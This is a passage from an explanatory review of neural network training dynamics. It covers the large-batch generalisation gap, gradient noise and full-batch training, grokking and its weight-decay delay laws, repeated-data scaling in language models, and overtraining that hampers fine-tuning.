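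dw/dt = e^(−w), so w = ln(1 + t)

if w starts at zero. The weight reaches 6.9 at time 1,000 and 13.8 at time 1,000,000. It moves slowly because the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident.

With many weights, the same growth happens along the direction that leaves the widest margin between the boundary and the nearest training examples. The gap between the classifier's margin and the best possible one shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Going from 1,000 steps to a million therefore roughly halves the gap, even though the training error has long been close to zero. A wider margin tends to help on new data, which would explain why longer training keeps improving accuracy.

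The proof covers a much simpler model than ResNet44, and it describes what happens after the model has separated the training data. Hoffer and colleagues measured distance early in training, when a deep network may still be misclassifying many examples. Neither explanation is established for these runs. Training on the full data set at every step would help distinguish them, because it would remove the noise that a random walk needs to cross barriers, but the logarithmic growth in logistic regression would continue.

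### Large batches without extra epochs

On some tasks, large-batch training can match the accuracy of small-batch training without taking as many steps. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs at every batch size. The error on validation images was 23.60 percent with a batch of 256 and 23.74 percent with a batch of 8,192, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The large-batch network took about 14,000 steps instead of 450,000. It finished in an hour on 256 processors, while the small-batch network took 29 hours on eight.

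They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, from 0.1 to 3.2. If the gradient hardly changes over 32 small steps, one step with 32 times as many examples and 32 times the learning rate ends up in nearly the same place. The gradient changes quickly at the start of training, so they increased the rate gradually over the first five epochs, which is called warm-up.

The result depended heavily on these choices. With a batch of 8,192, the error was 41.67 percent when the learning rate stayed at 0.1, and 26.22 percent when it was scaled by the square root of the batch size, as Hoffer and colleagues had done. Proportional scaling without warm-up gave 24.84 percent. A researcher who kept the small-batch learning rate would have measured a gap of 18 percentage points and might have blamed it on the batch size. But Hoffer and colleagues found proportional scaling less effective on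 CIFAR-10, so no single rule works everywhere.

When large batches did worse in these experiments, they also fitted the training data less well. At a batch size of 16,384, validation error rose to 24.79 percent, and training error stayed higher than in the small-batch run throughout training. This is a failure of optimisation, unlike the gap Keskar and colleagues reported, where large and small batches had about the same training accuracy.

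A limit on how high the learning rate can go would explain that failure better than too few steps would. Goyal and colleagues repeated the comparison with 6.8 million images, again for 90 epochs, so every run had about five times as many steps. Accuracy still started to fall at about the same batch size.

Shallue and colleagues tuned each batch size separately and found no evidence that larger batches necessarily reduce final accuracy. On MNIST and a similar data set of clothing images, the best accuracies were almost the same at all batch sizes, although reaching them took millions of steps with small batches and thousands of epochs with large ones. They could not train their language models long enough to make the same comparison.

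Very large batches on ImageNet did need extra regularisation. Without it, ResNet-50 could not reach the target of 25 percent error within the training budget at batch sizes above 16,384. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the right class, reduced the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no visible effect at small ones. Neither a stronger penalty on the weights nor random noise added to the gradients helped.

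### Equal steps at much larger batch sizes

If the gap came only from too few steps, it should disappear when every batch size gets the same number of steps. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested this with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Every run had 9,765 steps and used ghost normalisation with groups of 64. They searched for the best learning rate at each batch size, training 15 networks for each rate and averaging the best 12.

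| Batch size | Epochs | Test accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 93.5% | 0.232 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 94.5% | 0.107 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 94.9% | 0.058 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 94.7% | 0.025 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 94.6% | 0.017 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 92.5% | 0.019 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 89.9% | 0.039 |

Up to a batch size of 8,192, the results agree with those of Hoffer and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 experiments stopped at 4,096. Above 8,192, accuracy falls sharply even though the number of steps is the same. The network with a batch of 32,768 fitted its training data better than the one with a batch of 2,048, yet it was 5 points less accurate on test images. Neither a poorly tuned learning rate nor too few steps can easily explain this generalisation gap. Too many passes through the data do not explain it either, at least at a batch size of 16,384, where shorter runs were no more accurate.

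Smith and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap to a lack of gradient noise, which they measure by the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B. Keeping this ratio constant with a larger batch requires a higher learning rate. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so training becomes unstable once η exceeds 2/λ. Beyond some batch size, the learning rate can't keep rising, and the noise decreases.

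They also measured the effect of longer training with small batches. With a batch size of 64, accuracy rose with the number of epochs and levelled off after about 800, four times the usual 200. Without batch normalisation, accuracy began to fall after 400 epochs. Since small-batch networks also benefit from some extra training, part of the improvement that Hoffer and colleagues obtained from longer runs may have had nothing to do with large batches.

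The extra time was most useful at a high learning rate. When Smith and colleagues increased training from 50 to 6,400 epochs, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, while the one that gave the highest test accuracy fell only by a factor of 2. This supports Hoffer and colleagues' advice to keep the rate high for longer. Smith and colleagues tested only one family of learning rate schedules, and they chose the rates by test accuracy, which slightly inflates the reported accuracies at every batch size.

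### Training with no gradient noise

Even if noise normally improves generalisation, something else might be able to replace it. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch, so each step was one epoch. They also kept the groups for batch normalisation fixed, but the images still varied through random crops and flips.

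| Training method | Steps | Epochs | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch of 128 | 117,000 | 300 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training closed a little over half of the 20-point gap, although that run also used a different learning rate schedule. Clipping the gradient, which prevented very long steps when training became unstable, brought the training loss close to that of SGD, but about two points of the gap in validation accuracy remained.

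A penalty on the gradients closed most of the rest. Geiping and colleagues divided the data into fixed blocks, calculated the gradient for each block, and added to the loss

(η/4) × average squared length of the block gradients

Earlier theory had suggested that SGD with finite steps behaves roughly as if its loss contained this term. The average squared length of the block gradients equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the block gradients. The penalty therefore favours weights for which the gradient is similar across different parts of the data, without any randomness. Accuracy reached 95.54 percent with blocks of 128 images and the 95.68 percent in the table with blocks of 32, whose gradients vary more.

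The same penalty raised ordinary SGD's accuracy only from 95.70 to 95.81 percent, so it was not simply a general improvement to training. Simple artificial noise worked less well. Adding it to the full-batch gradient lowered accuracy from 75 to 61 percent, and multiplying the gradient by random factors raised accuracy only to 79 percent.

Geiping and colleagues also removed the randomness from the crops and flips by generating ten altered copies of each image before training. The full-batch network still reached 95.11 percent accuracy, compared with 95.20 percent for SGD on the same images. The method worked on three other modern image classifiers without further tuning, and on the older VGG-16 after a small adjustment to the clipping.

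These results are compatible with those of Smith and colleagues. Gradient noise helps under standard training, but an explicit penalty can have nearly the same effect. The results also show that a network can generalise well without small batches or an equal number of steps, since the full-batch runs took 39 times fewer steps than SGD. However, the full-batch runs needed far more computation, because they made ten times as many passes through the data and required additional gradient calculations for the penalty.

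### The disagreement since 2022

*A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) questions whether anyone has solved the problem, mainly because researchers applied their remedies only to large batches. Ghost normalisation, for example, also improves small-batch networks. The paper cites experiments in which warm-up, various optimisers and even exponentially longer training failed to match small-batch accuracy beyond a certain batch size.

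This criticism applies to Hoffer and colleagues, but less to the later work. Smith and colleagues used ghost normalisation and tuned the learning rate at every batch size, and Geiping and colleagues tested their penalty on SGD. Those experiments still mostly used image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a small data set on which researchers have spent years tuning small-batch training.

Research on distributed training continues to treat the gap as an open practical problem. *On Using Large-Batches in Federated Learning* (2025), on training across devices that keep their own data, still attributes the gap to sharp minima. *Tula* (2026) reports that test accuracy fell with larger batches in every image classifier tested. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 82 to 37 percent as the batch size rose from 128 to 2,048, and MobileNetv3's fell from 80 to 20 percent as the batch size rose from 256 to 8,192.

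Such large drops are more likely to come from the training settings than from the lack of noise. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, with a tuned learning rate and equal steps, accuracy fell only 5 points between batch sizes of 2,048 and 32,768. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, an unsuitable learning rate alone lowered accuracy by 18 points. Test accuracy alone cannot distinguish these causes. If training accuracy falls too, the network needs more steps or a better learning rate. Only a drop in test accuracy at equal training loss is evidence of worse generalisation.

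This distinction matters less for large language models, which rarely repeat their data. Too large a batch mainly slows their optimisation. The critical batch size describes this problem, and more training steps can reduce it.

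## What happens when training goes on after the data have been memorised?

Grokking, in which a network generalises long after memorising its training data, happens only if there is a better solution than memorising and the data set is large enough to favour that solution. Regularisation, such as weight decay, usually speeds up the shift to generalising. If the network cannot reach a better solution, extra training helps little, and it can harm language models.

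### A million steps of modular division

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to divide numbers modulo 97. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such problems, and the network trained on a random half of them. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

The network answered nearly every training problem correctly after fewer than 1,000 steps. On the half of the problems it had not seen, it showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000, and its accuracy approached 100 percent only near step one million. The loss on these unseen problems rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, as in ordinary overfitting, and then fell. Anyone who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have seen a network that had memorised its training data and was getting worse on unseen problems.

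The time a network takes to generalise depends steeply on the amount of data. On another task, combining two rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues varied the share of all problems used for training. Between 25 and 30 percent, each one-point reduction in that share raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. Going from 30 to 25 percent therefore made it five to eight times as long, while the time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, training and validation accuracy rose almost together. The longest delays occurred near the smallest data set from which the network could generalise within its training budget.

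### What changes inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and used every training pair at each step, so the run had no gradient noise. Grokking therefore does not require noise to push the weights over a barrier.

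The trained network places the numbers around a circle. It turns a number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two angles wraps around the circle just as modular addition wraps around at 113. For each possible answer c, the network then computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which equals 1 when c is correct. With one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, for example, the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

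Nanda and colleagues then measured how much the network relied on these five frequencies throughout the run. They calculated the training loss after removing the frequencies from the output, and the loss after removing everything else. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the data without using the frequencies. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses were flat, but removing the frequencies raised the training loss more and more, so the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with calculated ones. The test loss fell suddenly between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when the memorised part faded away.

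The network had therefore largely learned its method for solving new problems before its accuracy on them rose. This progress was hidden, as on the parity plateau, and Nanda and colleagues could measure it only after finding the five frequencies in the finished network.

### Why weight decay favours the general solution

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Once a network fits its training data, the gradient is small, and weight decay pushes the network towards solutions that fit the data with smaller weights. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, because the network has to store something for each one, while a general rule needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are.

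This explains why the size of the data set matters. Below some number of examples, memorising them takes smaller weights than learning the rule, so weight decay no longer favours generalisation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues (2023) used this argument to predict two new effects, and then observed them. In ungrokking, a network that already generalises stops doing so when training continues on a data set that is too small. In semi-grokking, the late improvement stops well short of full accuracy.

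Other evidence also suggests that weight decay matters. In experiments by Power and colleagues, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data as those trained with most other changes. Nanda and colleagues found that weaker decay delayed grokking, and that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation.

However, the million-step division run used no weight decay. Power and colleagues left it out to show how late generalisation can begin. The main run by Nanda and colleagues lasted 40,000 steps, and the division run had not begun to generalise by that point. Networks that failed to grok without regularisation may therefore have been stopped too early. Alternatively, something else in the division run, such as noise from its small batches, may have acted as weak regularisation.

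The size of the initial weights also affects whether grokking occurs. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally occur, and eliminated it on arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes both results to control of the initial weights. A network that starts with large weights can fit the data without first finding a small-weight solution.

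### A law for the length of the delay

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* turns this account into a formula. Let V be the sum of the squared weights. The delay between memorising and generalising should then be proportional to

(1 / ηλ) × ln(V at memorisation / V after grokking)

If only weight decay changes the weights, each step multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)², or about 1 − 2ηλ, so shrinking V by a given ratio takes about ln(ratio)/(2ηλ) steps. For addition modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, V fell from about 4,300 to 307. The formula gives roughly 1,320 steps for that drop, and the measured delay averaged 950.

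The formula predicts changes in the delay less accurately. As the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the predicted delay fell from 1,679 to 1,004 steps, while the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585. The predicted direction was correct, but the measured drop was more than twice as large as the predicted one.

The learning-rate experiment is a harder test. If the ratio of the norms stays the same, the time should be inversely proportional to η:

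| Learning rate | Average steps to generalise | Increase over the row above | Increase expected from 1/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | – | – |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 2.1 times | 2 times |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 3.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 6.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 2.8 times | 2 times |

The paper attributes all four increases to halving the rate, but the step from 0.0005 to 0.0002 is a 2.5-fold cut. Even so, every increase is larger than the formula predicts. Over the whole range, cutting the rate 20-fold made the wait 119 times longer. The last average excludes one of the five runs, which never generalised, so the true figure is probably higher.

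The paper reports that a straight line in 1/η, where η is the learning rate, explains 92 percent of the variance in waiting times, and takes this as confirmation of the formula. But the line has an intercept of about −10,700 steps, so it gives negative waiting times at the two highest learning rates. The times in the table are also measured from the start of training, so they include memorisation, which the formula does not describe.

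With weight decay λ between 0.1 and 1, all ten runs at each setting grokked, taking 12,700 steps on average at λ = 0.1 and 2,100 at λ = 1. At λ = 2, only three of ten runs grokked, after more than 40,000 steps. At λ = 5 none did, because decay that strong keeps the weights too small for the network to memorise the data.

No run grokked at λ = 0.01 or below, and the paper treats this as a separate regime in which the weights have no gap to cross. But those runs lasted only 15,000 steps, which is too short to show whether grokking would happen. If V has to shrink by a factor of about seven, as it did at λ = 0.1, the formula predicts a delay of about 100,000 steps at λ = 0.01.

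### Is it the shrinking that matters?

The same research group tested the mechanism more directly in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026). They set two constants from runs at one setting and predicted the delay in 26 runs with other learning rates and decay strengths. The average error was 17.7 percent, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. This supports the formula much better than the earlier learning-rate experiment did. However, when the modulus changed to 53, the average error was 67 percent.

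They also intervened in six runs at the moment of memorisation, either holding the total size of the weights constant or switching off weight decay. None of these runs generalised, whereas all three ordinary runs later did.

Another intervention suggests that making the weights smaller is not enough by itself. When Truong and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 0.9 at memorisation, the delay changed by only +80 steps, with a 95 percent interval from −353 to +419. Their formula implies that it should have shortened by about 420 steps. The evidence is thin, with only three runs, but there is good reason to expect this result, because scaling all the weights by the same factor leaves most of the network's answers unchanged.

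For the network to generalise, the direction of its weight vector has to change. In the runs that generalised, it had turned about 47 degrees since memorisation by the time accuracy on unseen problems jumped. In the six blocked runs, it turned only about 12 degrees. Weight decay probably matters because it keeps the network moving among solutions that fit the training data until the network reaches one that also works on new data.

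A delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) can also arise in a network that learns no new features at all. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved a linear model with more weights than training examples. Some changes to its weights have no effect on the training predictions, so the training data cannot correct errors there. Only weight decay removes them, over a time proportional to

(1 − β) / (ηλ)

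where β is the momentum. Momentum of 0.9 therefore makes the wait a tenth as long as no momentum. Test error keeps falling throughout this time, although the training error reached its final level long before.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) also concludes that models with fixed features and models that learn features share this scaling. So measuring the delay at several learning rates cannot show whether a network is building something like the circle method or only losing leftover errors. Distinguishing the two requires examining the network's internals, as Nanda and colleagues did.

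### Small models can skip the delay

If grokking means memorising first and generalising later, a network that memorises slowly should not grok. Song and Ye (2026) tested this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* by training two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division. For each size, they measured how long the network took to generalise and how long it took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information.

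Small networks generalised without delay, even when they could memorise the whole training set. Larger networks memorised faster, and delayed generalisation (grokking) appeared at around the size where memorising became quicker than generalising. Across ten moduli from 97 to 139, the rank correlation between this crossing size and the size at which grokking began was 0.988. Grokking typically began at a size about 32 percent below the crossing, so the crossing size predicts the trend across moduli better than it predicts the exact size at which grokking begins.

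These delays were far shorter than the one in the million-step run. In one run, a network reached 99 percent accuracy on its training data at epoch 55 and on unseen problems at epoch 95, about 500 steps later. Song and Ye counted a model size as grokking if all ten runs had a delay of at least one epoch. Their results show at what model size the delay begins, but are less informative about what makes it extremely long.

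The study also includes a comparison of batch sizes, which is easy to misread. The time to memorise random answers grew roughly as

e^(γf)

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. Song and Ye estimated the capacity at about 0.785 bits per parameter. With minibatches, γ was 17.6, and with the full data set at every step, it was 7.2. Going from 10 to 30 percent of capacity therefore multiplied the memorisation time by about 34 with minibatches and by about 4 with full batches.

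So γ describes how much harder memorising becomes as the network fills up, not a grokking delay. The result suggests that gradient noise especially hinders memorising when capacity is scarce. Song and Ye would expect the opposite if the network needed noise to cross a barrier, since less noise would then make the increase steeper. They kept dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, in both cases, so the full-batch runs still had some randomness. The comparison does not include the time to generalise, so it does not show whether full-batch training makes grokking come sooner or later.

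Song and Ye's results on weight decay do not match the norm law. They found that the time to generalise scaled as λ^−0.51, where λ is the strength of the decay, so decay ten times weaker made it about 3.2 times longer. The law predicts that the delay after memorisation would be ten times longer. Their measured time includes memorisation, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is the normalisation layers in their transformers, which make the output depend less on the overall size of the weights. In a simpler network they built for comparison, the exponent was −0.94 without normalisation and −0.45 with full normalisation.

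Their networks generalised at λ = 0.01, where the shorter runs in the norm-law paper all failed. At some model sizes, even the runs with no weight decay all showed a delay, although dropout still provided some regularisation.

### When there is no better solution within reach

Longer training cannot help if the data contain no rule to find, as with random labels. Even when a rule exists, a network may fail to find it. Power and colleagues trained networks on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and the networks memorised the training data without generalising, even when given 95 percent of all the problems. Training was limited to 100,000 steps. The million-step division run had barely started to generalise by that point, so more training might have helped here too, but nothing in the results suggests that it would.

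A network may already have found the rule by the time it fits the training data, leaving nothing to gain from further training. In the norm-law experiments, all 15 networks trained on sparse parity learned the training and test examples at about the same time. Their weights were larger at the end than when they first fitted the data, so they did not move from a memorising solution with large weights to one with smaller weights. Edelman and colleagues did see parity networks memorise first, but on small data sets.

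Ordinary text lies between these extremes. It has a lot of structure, but no short rule predicts all of it, and a model trained repeatedly on the same text gains less from each pass.

### Going over the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly this gain shrinks by training language models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, counting repeats. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a validation loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion different tokens.

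They summarised their runs with a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth:

U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(n − 1)/15.4))]

where U is the number of different tokens and n is the number of epochs. Four epochs are worth about 3.7 epochs of new text, 16 are worth 10.6, and 40 are worth 15.2. However long training continues, the total never exceeds 16.4. Unlike grokking, this curve has no late jump, and most of the benefit comes in the early passes.

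The formula levels off but can never turn downwards, so it cannot describe overfitting. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied overfitting, assuming a fixed supply of text and unlimited computation. With 200 million tokens, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss on new text. The best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value, and with regularisation tuned this way, the loss kept falling as models got larger.

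Combining the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. The researchers estimated that their best recipe could match the standard one with about a fifth of the data. The number of useful passes therefore depends on the regularisation as well as on the text. A model that overfits at the usual weight decay may still learn more from the same data with stronger regularisation.

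### Better pretraining, worse fine-tuning

More training can also harm a model even while it is still improving at its original task. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of the billion-parameter model OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and trained each one to follow instructions. After this training, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens in pretraining scored over 2 percent worse on several standard tests than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion.

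Longer pretraining can leave a model worse after fine-tuning, possibly because it makes the model more sensitive to any change in its weights. In experiments on small models, random noise of a fixed size added to the weights did more damage the longer the models had been pretrained. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it can make an overtrained model lose more than it gains.

This is a different problem from memorising a small data set, and a lack of new text does not cause it. The pretraining loss can keep falling while the model becomes harder to adapt, so a developer has to detect the problem by fine-tuning copies of the model from several points in the run and comparing the results.
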